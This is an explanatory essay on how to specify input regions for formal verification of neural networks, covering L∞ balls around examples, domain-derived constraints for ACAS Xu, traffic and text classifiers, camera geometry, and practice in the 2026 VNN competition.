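# Choosing the input region for neural network verification: keeping in-distribution inputs and excluding noise

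## What a verifier proves and why the set of inputs matters

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods that tries to prove mathematically that a trained network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Each of its layers takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, using weights set during training, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. People want proofs because ordinary testing checks one input at a time, and a network that advises pilots or reads medical scans will receive inputs that no tester tried.

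The statement to prove has the form

> for every x in R, f(x) satisfies P

where f is the network, R is the input region and P is the property. Many papers call R the precondition and P the postcondition. A verifier is a program that takes all three and either proves the statement, returns a counterexample (an x inside R for which f(x) breaks P) or gives up. Some tools, known as falsifiers, only look for counterexamples.

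The application usually determines the network and the property, but someone has to choose the region R, which is often hard. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) explain the difficulty in terms of partial functions in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*. Engineers train a network to approximate a function that is defined only on inputs from the data distribution, which are a tiny fraction of the lists of numbers the network accepts. Toledo and colleagues argue that the network's behaviour on all other inputs "should be considered as undefined". If R includes such inputs, a proof attempt can fail because of outputs that nobody specified.

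### Two sensors and two kinds of verifier

In this example, a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each a sensor reading scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Both sensors measure the same quantity with small errors, so real pairs of readings satisfy |x1 − x2| ≤ 0.05. The unit square contains all conceivable pairs, and the real ones form a narrow strip along its diagonal that covers a little under a tenth of its area. The property to verify is that the output is at most 0.1. Network A computes ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5).

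A constraint solver searches for a counterexample. It writes the region, the network's arithmetic and the negation of the property as one list of conditions, and looks for numbers that satisfy them all. If none exist, the property holds. Weighted sums give linear equations, which the simplex algorithm handles well, but a ReLU is two straight lines joined at a corner. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends simplex to handle ReLUs and tests the solver on the networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. According to the short account in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, repairs the mismatch as it searches, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. Network A on the strip needs just one split. If x1 − x2 − 0.5 is zero or less, the output is 0, which is within the limit. If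 it is positive, the output can exceed 0.1 only when x1 − x2 exceeds 0.6, which the strip rules out, so the property holds. A network with many ReLUs can produce an enormous number of such cases, and *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) notes that constraint-based methods are complete (they always find a counterexample if there is one) but can take a long time to prove that a property holds.

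Bound propagation, a form of abstract interpretation, pushes the whole region through the network layer by layer instead of examining single inputs. At each step it keeps a simple shape that contains every possible value. The simplest shape is an interval. Over the unit square, x1 and x2 each lie in [0, 1], so x1 − x2 − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5] and the output of Network A lies in [0, 0.5]. An upper bound of 0.1 or less would have proved the property, but a bound of 0.5 leaves the property undecided, because the interval may contain outputs that the network never produces. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, branch and bound, which divides the problem into smaller ones and tries again on each. If we divide the square into quarters, x1 − x2 cannot exceed 0.5 in three of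 them, so the output is 0 and the property holds there. The fourth quarter, where x1 is at least 0.5 and x2 is at most 0.5, contains the point (1, 0), where the output is 0.5 and the property fails.

Intervals also can't represent relations between inputs, which limits the regions they can describe. On the strip, each sensor taken alone still ranges over all of [0, 1], so an analysis that stores one interval per input starts from the full square, even when the user asked about the strip, and arrives at [0, 0.5] again. One can instead cover the diagonal with many small squares, each needing its own small proof, or use shapes with slanted sides, such as zonotopes and star sets, that retain the relation between x1 and x2.

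With either method, a proof about a network that computes with exact real numbers does not strictly carry over to the deployed network, which runs on rounded ones. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, a standard language for verification problems, that many solvers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers.

### Two ways a region goes wrong

So Network A passes on the strip and fails on the square. Its violations fill the triangle where x1 − x2 exceeds 0.6, which is 8% of the square, and no real pair of readings comes near it. The square is an over-inclusive region because it contains inputs outside the distribution. The point (1, 0) is a spurious violation, a counterexample that lies in the specified region but is not an input anyone meant to cover. The verification literature uses "spurious counterexample" differently, as in *Counterexample Guided Branching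 via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), to mean a point that breaks the property only under the verifier's loosened bounds. Such a point shows where the approximation is too coarse, and tighter bounds can remove it. They can't remove (1, 0), because Network A does output 0.5 there.

Network B computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.7). If the engineer has mostly seen mid-range readings, they might ask for a proof over the box where x1 and x2 are both between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum never exceeds 1.2 there, so the output is always 0 and any verifier will return a correct proof. But both sensors can read 1, and at (1, 1) the output is 0.3. The property fails for every real pair whose sum exceeds 1.8, which is roughly 9% of the strip. The box is under-inclusive, meaning that it leaves out inputs the network will receive in use. Its coverage, the probability that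 a real input falls inside it, is about 18% if real pairs are spread evenly over the strip, and could be much higher or lower if they aren't.

A region can exclude real inputs and include unreal ones at the same time. The small box misses most of the real inputs, yet 56% of its area lies off the strip, because it includes pairs like (0.4, 0.6) that two working sensors would never give. A network that computes ReLU(x2 − x1) outputs 0.2 at that point and so fails on the box, though its output never exceeds 0.05 on the strip.

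A proof over a region also holds over every subset of it, and a counterexample in a region is also a counterexample in every superset. Neither rule works in reverse. Network A's counterexample disappears when the region shrinks from the square to the strip, and Network B's proof fails when the box grows to include (1, 1). If a region contains all real inputs, a proof over it therefore establishes the property for all of them, but an engineer who finds a violation must still check whether that input is real. If a region lies wholly inside the real inputs, every violation is genuine, but a proof doesn't cover the real inputs outside the region. The small box neither contains all the real inputs nor lies wholly inside them, so neither a proof nor a violation found there automatically carries over to the real inputs.

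Shrinking the region is not a safe choice either. A property that holds over a region also holds over any smaller region inside it, and every property holds over the empty region, so a proof may succeed just because the region leaves out the inputs that violate the property.

### Local and global properties

Someone can draw the right region by hand when a network's input is two sensor readings, but nobody can do this for photographs. Researchers have worked mainly with two kinds of property, which differ in how much of the input space they cover.

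A local property applies only in a small neighbourhood of one given example. The standard case is local robustness, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the requirement that a classifier give the same label to an image x0 and any slightly perturbed version of it. The region is usually a ball, the set of all x within some distance ε of x0. If distance means the largest change in any one pixel, the ball is a box centred on x0.

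A global property applies over the whole input space or a large part of it. Abu Zaid and colleagues give the example of fairness, which requires the network to return the same output for any two inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as a loan applicant's sex. This requirement doesn't refer to any particular applicant, so there is no example to centre a ball on.

Abu Zaid and colleagues criticize both local and global properties. Like testing, local properties depend on the quality of the data set that supplies the examples. If all the recorded sensor readings lay between 0.4 and 0.6, small balls around them would miss the fault in Network B, just as the box does. Global properties cover parts of the input space that may need no proof, including noise inputs and areas where the training data were too sparse for the network to learn anything.

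A noise input, such as an image of random pixels, differs from a small perturbation of a real input, although people in the field also call slightly perturbed pictures "noisy". A photograph of a stop sign in which every pixel has shifted by 1/255 of the brightness range still looks like a stop sign, and a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake. An image whose pixels come from a random number generator shows nothing, so it is unclear what the right answer would be. An image from CIFAR-10, a common data set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. A local region that allows each number to move by 1/255 in either direction contains only images close to the original photograph, and it fills at most about one part in 10^6468 of the space of all such images. Almost everything in the rest of that space looks like static, so a global region over raw pixels is nearly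 all noise.

### Present practice: the 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020, and its problem sets show how researchers write input regions for other people's tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered thirteen tools. Each problem consists of a network, an input region with a property, and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

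α,β-CROWN, from a group of mostly American universities, won the main track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 2,279. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, scored 1,814, and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, scored 1,726.

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine GPU-based linear bound propagation with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

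The proposers of each problem set define its input regions, which vary widely. Most of the image sets use balls around test photographs, with ε between 1/255 and 8/255 in several. The ACAS Xu problems constrain five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. The cersyve set, on safety certificates for control systems, uses the entire bounded state space, which has two to six dimensions. In safeNLP, on sentence classification, the region is the smallest box that contains the numerical encodings of a sentence's reworded variants, and other points in the box may not encode any sentence. A few sets define the region over the inputs of an image generator, so the classifier or controller that follows it receives only generated images.

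Some of these regions are over-inclusive, like the square around the strip. For MetaRoom, the region is a box that spans the lowest to the highest value each pixel takes as a camera moves a tiny amount along or around one axis. The images the camera can produce form only a curve through this 5,376-dimensional box. In a set on electric power grids, the perturbation of the load "does not exactly match physical laws", as its proposers acknowledge.

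The competition's specification language is no longer the obstacle. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the version that Roy and colleagues define, the two-sensor problem takes five lines after the declaration of the network:

```
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (<= (- X[0] X[1]) 0.05))
(assert (<= (- X[1] X[0]) 0.05))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.1))
```

The last line is the negated property, because a query describes the counterexample that the solver should look for. The middle two lines define the strip. Writing those two lines requires knowledge that isn't part of the language, and for a camera image nobody knows what the corresponding lines would be.

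In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the input constraints by a small numerical margin. They stopped in 2026 because a property that holds over the written region may fail over a slightly larger one, so two tools could give contradictory answers and both be right. A submitted input must now satisfy the written constraints exactly. The organisers run it through the network themselves and compare the output with the property, allowing a tolerance of 0.0001. A counterexample that relies on this tolerance brings the tool no penalty, but it does not count against another tool's proof. The score does not depend on whether the input is meaningful. The point (1, 0) would earn 10 points for a tool that falsified Network A on the square, and so would an image of static in any region that admits one. This rule is sensible for a contest between tools, since it leaves the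 meaning of the region to whoever wrote it.

Researchers disagree about how to specify the input region. The most common practice is to use small neighbourhoods around real examples, and a second approach derives the region from knowledge of the domain. When no one can write the region down, some groups learn it by restricting inputs to those that a generative model can produce, that a density model rates as likely enough, or that activate a familiar pattern of neurons in the network being verified. Others would leave the noise in, or estimate probabilities instead of using a fixed region. These differences reflect a dispute over whether "in-distribution" has a formal definition.

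## Verifying small neighbourhoods of real examples

Most proofs about image classifiers cover a small ball around one picture from the test set. If x0 is the picture and ε the radius, the region is

> R = { x : ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε }, where ‖x − x0‖∞ is the largest value of |xᵢ − x0ᵢ| over all pixels i

and the property is that the correct label keeps a higher score than every other label. This measure of distance is called the L∞ norm, and it lets every pixel move up or down by ε independently of the rest. On the usual scale, where black is 0 and white is 1, an ε of 0.05 allows each pixel to change by about 13 of 255 grey levels. Researchers usually fix ε in advance, run the verifier on a sample of test pictures, and report the share that pass, which they call robust accuracy.

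A small box around a real example also suits existing verification tools. Interval bound propagation already starts from a box. When the box is small, many ReLUs receive only positive or only negative inputs, so a solver can treat them as linear and has fewer cases to check.

### Why researchers use balls

An engineer can specify a ball with one example and a radius, without modelling the data or defining what a digit or a stop sign looks like in general. The centre of the ball is always a real input.

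The ball is also the right region for a particular threat, because it contains exactly the images that an attacker can produce by changing each pixel of x0 by at most ε. A proof rules out all such attacks on x0, including those nobody has thought of yet. A failed search for an attack doesn't rule them out, because it may have missed one.

In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) wanted to prove their properties for all "reasonable" inputs, but found this set hard to define in most applications. They ask, for instance, "what is a reasonable input to a model recognizing handwritten digits?" They therefore settled for what they call a weaker verification, a proof over a ball around each test point. Test points are valid samples from the data distribution, and they assume that nearby inputs are reasonable too.

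That assumption is plausible for a faint change to a photograph, but it can fail. One of their networks predicts a pendulum's motion from its horizontal position, vertical position and angular velocity. The end of the pendulum can only move along a circle, so a box around a real input also contains positions that the pendulum can't reach.

### How little the balls cover

Suppose a verifier has proved the property for a ball around every training example. With the two sensors, 21 balls of radius 0.05, centred on (0, 0), (0.05, 0.05) and so on up to (1, 1), contain every real pair of readings, which is full coverage. Coverage is far lower for MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each.

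Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) make this criticism of the usual practice, which they call "data as specification", in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. They show a test image of a 1 whose nearest training image is 0.5294 away in the L∞ norm. Changing that training image by 0.2 can make a network classify it as an 8. Any ball around the training image on which the property holds must therefore have a radius below 0.2, which is too small to include the test image.

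This is only one example, and the study doesn't report how far each test image is from its nearest training image. Geng and colleagues instead plotted the distances between all pairs of MNIST images with the same label. Even the closest pair in each class is much farther apart than 0.05, the largest radius in VNN-COMP 2021. A ball of that radius around one image therefore never contains another image of the same digit. They report that neighbourhoods of training images cover 0% of test images, and propose defining regions by which neurons are active instead.

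The distances are so large because the L∞ norm depends only on the pixel that differs most. If two people draw almost the same digit 1, but one stroke is a pixel further to the left, some pixel is close to white in one image and close to black in the other. The distance is then close to 1, although a reader would hardly notice the difference.

Once the balls reach a radius of 0.5, the property cannot hold around images of two different digits. Every image is within 0.5 of the uniform grey image in which each pixel has the value 0.5, so the balls around a 1 and an 8 both contain this grey image. A classifier gives it only one label, so the property must fail in at least one of the two balls, however the classifier was trained. In the example above, a ball around the training image would need a radius of 0.5294 to reach the test image, and at that radius a classifier could satisfy the property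 for at most one of the ten digits.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured how large the balls can be in practice in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They took 12 MNIST classifiers common in the verification literature and the first 100 training and first 100 test images, leaving out the images that each network misclassified. For each remaining image, they searched for the largest radius at which a verifier could prove that the label stays correct. The search chose from radii between 0.001 and 0.399 in steps of 0.002, moving up after a proof and down after a counterexample. Each query had a one-hour limit, and if some queries ran out of time or memory, they recorded the largest radius with a proof.

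The average provable radius on the test images was between 0.027 and 0.068, depending on the network. The smallest radius was 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level. For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of larger ones.

Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from images that an attack has altered, can make the balls much larger. It raised the average radius for one of these networks from about 0.07 to 0.290, but test accuracy fell from 94% to 78%. For a convolutional network, the average radius rose from 0.127 to 0.288 and accuracy stayed at about 99%. Both radii are still little more than half of 0.5294.

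The measurements are much less complete for colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, Bosman and colleagues used α,β-CROWN with an hour per query and graphics cards with 11 GB of memory. The verifier failed to settle any query for 19% to 62% of the test images, depending on the network and its training. Newer hardware and tools would probably settle more queries and so measure the largest safe radius more precisely, but they can't enlarge it.

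### Larger regions from clusters of examples

One way to get larger regions is to let the data determine their size, as *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) does. It starts with k-means, which sorts points into k clusters so that each point belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre (the average of the cluster's members). It sets k to the number of labels. *DeepSafe* then reruns k-means on any cluster that contains examples with different labels, until every cluster has a single label.

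Each cluster's region is then all points within distance r of its centre, where r is the average distance of the members from the centre. The radius is the average rather than the maximum distance because the true label may change near the edge of a cluster. The region therefore leaves out every member that is further than average from the centre.

Gopinath and colleagues assume that all points in such a region should have the cluster's label. For each wrong label, they use Reluplex to search for a point in the region where that label scores at least as high as the right one. If there is none, the region is safe against that label. Guarantees against only some labels can be useful, because a car that mistakes a green light for a yellow one may do no harm, but it should never mistake green for red.

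The method worked best on ACAS Xu, whose networks take five numbers as input. About 2.66 million labelled inputs gave 7,100 clusters with more than one member, averaging about 375 inputs each. Reluplex checked the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours for each, and proved 18 of them safe against every wrong label. It found counterexamples in six, and most of the others timed out on at least some labels. The 18 proofs show that a verifier can handle regions whose size comes from the data, but they cover only a small fraction of the clusters.

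The proved regions are also smaller than the clusters suggest. Gopinath and colleagues clustered the ACAS Xu inputs by Euclidean distance, which Reluplex can't express, so for the proofs they switched to L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all the inputs, and kept the same r. The region within L1 distance r of a centre lies inside the Euclidean ball of radius r, but in five dimensions it fills only about 5% of the ball's volume.

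The method gained almost nothing on MNIST. The 60,000 training images gave 4,524 clusters of about 13 images each, and another 3,029 images ended up alone, with a radius of zero. None of the ten densest clusters was safe. Eight had counterexamples for all nine wrong labels, and the other two for all but one. The centre of such a cluster is also an average of several images, so the region is no longer centred on a real input.

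Unrepresentative training data can also make a cluster's label wrong for part of its region, and the network may give those inputs the same wrong label, as Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge. The verifier would then prove that the network assigns the cluster's label throughout the region, even though some of those inputs should have a different label.

### The ball as a test of stability

Defenders of the ball can accept all these measurements and reply that it is meant to test stability, that is, whether a small change to a real input can change the network's output, and not to describe the distribution. Testing a sample of real inputs this way gives information about other inputs from the same distribution, just as bending a sample of steel rods until they break gives information about other rods from the same factory.

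The results of Bosman and colleagues support this reading. They found no statistically significant difference between the provable radii of training and test images for any of the 12 ordinary MNIST networks. With at most 100 images in each group, the test could have missed a small difference, but the result suggests that an engineer can estimate how stable a network will be on new images from the same source. Each proof still gives certainty only within its own ball. The estimate for new images is statistical, like test accuracy, and it fails if those images come from a different source.

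Some evidence also suggests that stability matters outside the balls. Qin and colleagues trained two networks to predict the motion of a damped pendulum, which should never gain energy. The networks had similar test accuracy, but the verifier proved the energy property for 64% of the balls with one network and only 35% with the other. When each network predicted 200 steps in a row, the first network's predicted pendulum stayed close to the true motion and came to rest, while the second's kept swinging. The experiment compared only one pair of networks, and the better one was trained with a penalty for breaking the energy rule, which may have improved both its proof rate and its long-run predictions. The proofs therefore detected a real difference between these two networks, but the experiment does not show how often they would do so for others.

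A stability test still needs a radius, and the choice can change which network looks better. Bosman and colleagues tested MNIST networks on training images. At a radius of 0.012, one network passed on 100% of the images and another on 93%, but at 0.04 the first passed on 49% and the second on 66%. They therefore recommend reporting the whole distribution of radii, which doesn't require choosing one beforehand.

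A network can also be stable without being correct. A classifier that calls every image a 1 is perfectly stable, and it passes the test on every ball around a real 1. Measuring robust accuracy reveals this fault because the test set contains other digits with known labels. If the verifier were fast enough, an engineer could try to avoid the coverage problem by drawing a new ball around each input as it arrives in use. That input would not yet have a label, so the proof could show only that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball, not that the answer is right.

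## Writing the region down from knowledge of the domain

A ball needs a recorded example at its center, but engineers who know what each input measures can write the region without examples, as a list of conditions such as |x1 − x2| ≤ 0.05 for the two sensors. The list covers inputs that nobody has recorded, and a colleague or regulator can read it and object to a particular condition. This only works if people can express what they know about the inputs in numbers.

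### Aircraft positions and speeds

ACAS Xu is the best case for this approach. The system tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. According to *Reluplex*, engineers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, then trained 45 networks totaling under 3 MB as a possible replacement. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It scores five pieces of advice: weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, strong right turn, and "clear of conflict", which calls for no turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

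*Reluplex* tests ten properties, each with its own input region. In property 3, an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and the network must not answer "clear of conflict". Property 7 forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, and its region covers nearly every possible encounter. Where property 3 sets only a lower limit, the table below uses the upper limit from property 7.

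| Input | Property 3 | Property 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder (feet) | 1,500 to 1,800 | 0 to 60,760 |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading (radians) | −0.06 to 0.06 | −π to π |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to own heading (radians) | 3.10 to π | −π to π |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 980 to 1,200 | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 960 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 |

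The solver proved property 3 on all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours total. It timed out on the one network tested for property 7. Property 3's input box fills only about one part in 40 million of property 7's, which helps explain the difference.

Two other properties failed, for different reasons. Property 8 limits the advice after a weak left turn when the vertical separation is large. The solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, so this was a real error that called for retraining. The table is very useful here because it supplies an intended answer to compare with the network's. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advice when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the engineers accepted this behaviour because the networks are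 strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The property itself was wrong, so a better region would not have helped.

All the points in these boxes are geometrically possible. Two aircraft can be at any distance and in any direction from each other, with any headings and speeds, so no equation constrains the five inputs the way the circle constrains a pendulum's coordinates. Some of the speeds are more doubtful. The upper limit of 1,200 feet per second is about 1,320 km/h, faster than sound at sea level. An intruder with a speed of zero could be a helicopter or a balloon, but not an aeroplane. Some states may also be impossible because the system's own earlier advice would have turned the aircraft away before it reached them. To exclude those states, an engineer would have to analyse whole flights rather than single inputs.

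The box for property 3 also leaves out many encounters that fit its description in words. The description mentions no speeds, but both aircraft in the box fly at more than 1,050 km/h, faster than airliners usually cruise, so the proof doesn't cover slower aircraft on the same collision course. At the speeds in the box, the two aircraft would meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. An exactly opposite heading is π or −π, about ±3.14, and the box misses half of the nearly head-on encounters because it includes headings from 3.10 upwards but not their mirror images from −3.10 downwards.

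The choice of networks is also part of the region. *Reluplex* leaves three networks out of property 3, and *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports that the property fails on one of them. That network is used for encounters where the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about 60 more seconds. They will have passed each other long before then, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice. Including this network would probably produce a spurious violation.

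All these flaws are easy to find because the region consists of a few numbers with units.

### Records of network traffic

In tabular data each input still has a meaning, but the inputs often depend on each other. Suppose a record of an internet connection lists the size of its largest packet and the total number of bytes sent. If the region sets a separate range for each number, it may contain a record with a 1,400-byte packet and a total of 500 bytes. No real connection produces this record, and the linear condition total ≥ largest packet excludes it. Ladner and colleagues note that the first version of the competition's specification language could not express linear conditions like this, which is one reason for version 2.0.

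Other relations are harder for a solver because they are not linear. The total packet size equals the mean packet size times the number of packets, which is a product of two unknowns if both can vary, and a standard deviation involves squares. In *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) avoided means and deviations by choosing different inputs. Their networks label connections as benign or malicious. For each of the first few packets, they receive its size, timing, direction and flags, which mark the packet's role, such as opening a connection. They also receive the protocol and the time since the last connection between the same two computers.

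This choice also lets an expert state the rules of the protocol. A normal web connection begins with a handshake of three packets, which Flood and colleagues describe as an outgoing packet of 52 bytes, an incoming one of 52 bytes and an outgoing one of 40 bytes, each with the proper flags. One of their properties requires the label "benign" for every record with a valid handshake, a valid web request, ordinary packet sizes, normal gaps between packets and enough time since the previous connection. Another requires "malicious" if the handshake is valid but the gaps are abnormal, because some attacks tie up a server by answering slowly.

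The first set of rules is rarely complete. When the verifier returned a counterexample, a person checked whether a real connection could produce it. If not, for example because it had a negative duration or an impossible combination of flags, they rewrote the region to exclude it. Some specifications needed more than 40 such rounds. This procedure finds missing rules efficiently, but only where the network fails, and a person who wrongly declares a counterexample impossible hides a real fault. It would be safer to justify each new rule from the protocol and check that no recorded connection breaks it.

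Computing time also limits the rules. Each of ten packets can travel in either direction, which gives 1,024 combinations to check. Flood and colleagues kept four common patterns, which reduced the work to 16 checks but covered only about 60% of the malicious training data.

They then measured coverage, which few verification studies do. For denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server, the attack regions with a proof contained 83% of the malicious connections in the test data. For attempts to guess passwords on SSH, a remote login service, the figure was 57%. The regions for benign traffic contained only 2.2% and 0.12% of the benign test connections. Flood and colleagues explain that these regions describe only particular kinds of benign traffic, which is reasonable, but the proofs therefore give almost no assurance against false alarms on the rest.

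The study also compares written regions with balls. The researchers trained one network on extra examples drawn from the written regions and another on perturbed examples from balls of radius 0.1, and verified each against its own kind of region. On denial-of-service attacks from a different data set, the first network had an F1 score of 0.91 (1 is perfect) and the second had 0.58, about the same as an ordinary network's 0.56. The improvement came from the training examples, not the proofs, and was measured on only one type of attack. But it suggests that the written conditions captured something about real attacks that small perturbations of known attacks did not.

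The networks had only about 44,000 parameters. One property carried over to larger networks with the same region, but the time to prove it rose from 41 seconds to about five and a half hours at 2.8 million parameters.

### Sentences

A text classifier receives each sentence as a list of numbers produced by another program, the embedding, and the verifier works on these numbers. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the example of a chatbot that must tell users it is a machine when they ask. People can ask "Are you a Robot?" in countless ways, and the classifier should recognise them all.

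The obvious region is a ball around the embedding of one such question, but a proof for that ball may cover infinitely many points and only one sentence. Unlike small changes to an image, small changes to an embedding usually don't produce another sentence. There are only finitely many sentences of up to, say, 30 words, so their embeddings are isolated points that fill none of the ball's volume. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. In their experiments, smaller balls were easier to verify but contained fewer new sentences.

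They therefore built regions from rewordings. A program produces variants of a question by changing letters, words or the whole sentence, and the region is a shape that encloses all their embeddings. The tightest convex shape, the convex hull, takes too much computation when the embedding has many dimensions, so researchers use boxes. A box can be far too large if the points lie along a diagonal, like the square in the two-sensor example. Casadio and colleagues rotate the box to line up with the points, which would give something close to the strip in that example. A verifier that accepts only upright boxes can still handle a rotated one if the engineer adds a layer to the network that undoes the rotation.

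These regions were both easier to verify than balls and more likely to contain new rewordings. The gain came partly from their better size and partly from their better shape. Most points inside them still don't correspond to any sentence, as in the competition's safeNLP problems, so a counterexample may be an input that no user could type.

The embedding can also put the wrong sentences in the region. When Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to reword "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", it returned "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding of this sentence falls inside the region, the proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies it. The verifier can't detect the mistake because it works only on embeddings, not words. The researchers had people judge the rewordings to catch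 such cases, and they propose reporting an embedding error alongside the share of regions with a proof.

### Operating conditions for cameras

Aviation engineers already write down the conditions under which a system may operate. EASA (2024), the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes these conditions at two levels in its guidance for machine learning. The operational domain covers the whole system and includes conditions such as geography and weather. The operational design domain refines these conditions for the part of the system that contains the network. EASA wants developers to use the design domain to choose training data and to monitor the data that arrive in operation. Under the guidance, the range of one parameter can depend on another, as it does for the two sensors in the strip.

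EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes them as a general framework, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation. Researchers are also trying to define the design domain more precisely. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), which has a co-author at Airbus, proposes explicit parameters and categories for the data a system may encounter. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, argues that developers have no further guidance on how to define these domains and offers a table format for doing so.

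For ACAS Xu, such a table could serve as the input region almost unchanged, because its parameters would be the network's inputs. A network that finds the runway in a camera image takes pixels as inputs, so a table with entries such as "daylight, runway visible, between 1 and 2 km away" would not directly define its input region.

Restricting the region to daylight images sets no useful limit on any single pixel. A painted marking may be almost white and a shadow almost black, so each pixel can still take nearly any value. Requiring the average brightness to exceed 0.3 would be a linear condition, but it would not exclude noise, because an image of random pixels has an average of about 0.5.

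"Runway visible" is harder still to specify, because it depends on how the pixels are arranged. A list of linear conditions that must all hold describes a convex region, which contains the average of any two of its members. If the region contains one photograph with the runway on the left and another with it on the right, it also contains their average, which shows two faint runways. The engineer could use a separate small region for each position of the runway, but would need a vast number of them. Alternatively, VNN-LIB 2.0 allows the query to include a second network that decides whether a runway is visible. That network's mistakes would then become errors in the region, and engineers would have to verify the second network too.

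### Camera geometry

There is a partial way around this problem. Although an image has thousands of pixels, the position of the runway in it depends on only a few numbers, which describe where the camera is and where it points. In the simplest model, the pinhole camera, a point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears

> F·X/Z pixels to the right of the image centre and F·Y/Z pixels below it

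where F is the focal length in pixels. Suppose F is 1,000 and the camera flies level, 60 metres above a runway that is 45 metres wide. When the near end of the runway is 1,000 metres ahead, it appears 45 pixels wide and 60 pixels below the centre. At 2,000 metres both numbers halve.

Let d be the distance to the near end and s the camera's sideways offset from the centre line. A simple drawing program g can then turn d and s into an image, with one shade for the runway and another for the grass. If the network f estimates the offset in metres, the engineer can ask for a proof that

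> |f(g(d, s)) − s| ≤ 5 for every d from 1,000 to 2,000 and every s from −20 to 20

This region has only two dimensions and contains no static. Its limits are operating conditions that an engineer can read and check. The model also gives the right answer, s, for each image, so we don't need to assume that nearby images share a label.

The verifier still has to handle g, which divides by distance and makes a pixel jump from one shade to the other when an edge crosses it. It can split the ranges into small cells, compute the lowest and highest value of each pixel within a cell, and prove the property over the resulting box of images. With cells of 10 metres by 1 metre, the near corners of the runway move sideways by at most about 1.5 pixels within a cell, so most pixels stay fixed. The full region needs 4,000 such proofs. These boxes, like those in the competition's MetaRoom problems, also contain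 images that the camera could not produce.

The number of cells grows quickly as the modeled flight becomes more realistic. A camera's position and orientation take six numbers, and dividing the range of each into 50 steps would make more than 15 billion cells. Engineers can limit the ranges, use larger cells where the network is stable, or prove the property for only a few movements at a time.

A proof over these images is also limited to drawings, which lack the tyre marks, wet patches and shadows of real runways and the changes in contrast caused by haze. An engineer can allow every pixel to differ from the drawing by up to ε, but an ε large enough to include a dark tyre mark on pale concrete allows the same change at every pixel independently, which brings back much of the noise. More detailed simulators can add weather and surface texture, but someone still has to check that their images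 match what the camera sees. Because geometry determines where the runway appears but not what it looks like, some researchers replace the drawing program with an image generator that has learned the runway's appearance from photographs.

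## Restricting inputs to the outputs of a generative model

Sydney Katz and colleagues used such a generator to verify a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator takes four numbers as input. Two give the aircraft's sideways position and its heading relative to the centre line, and the other two, as Ladner and colleagues explain, account for changes in the surroundings. An engineer can name the first two and set limits on them. For photographs of clothes or busy streets, nobody knows which numbers to list, so the generator has to learn all of them from the data.

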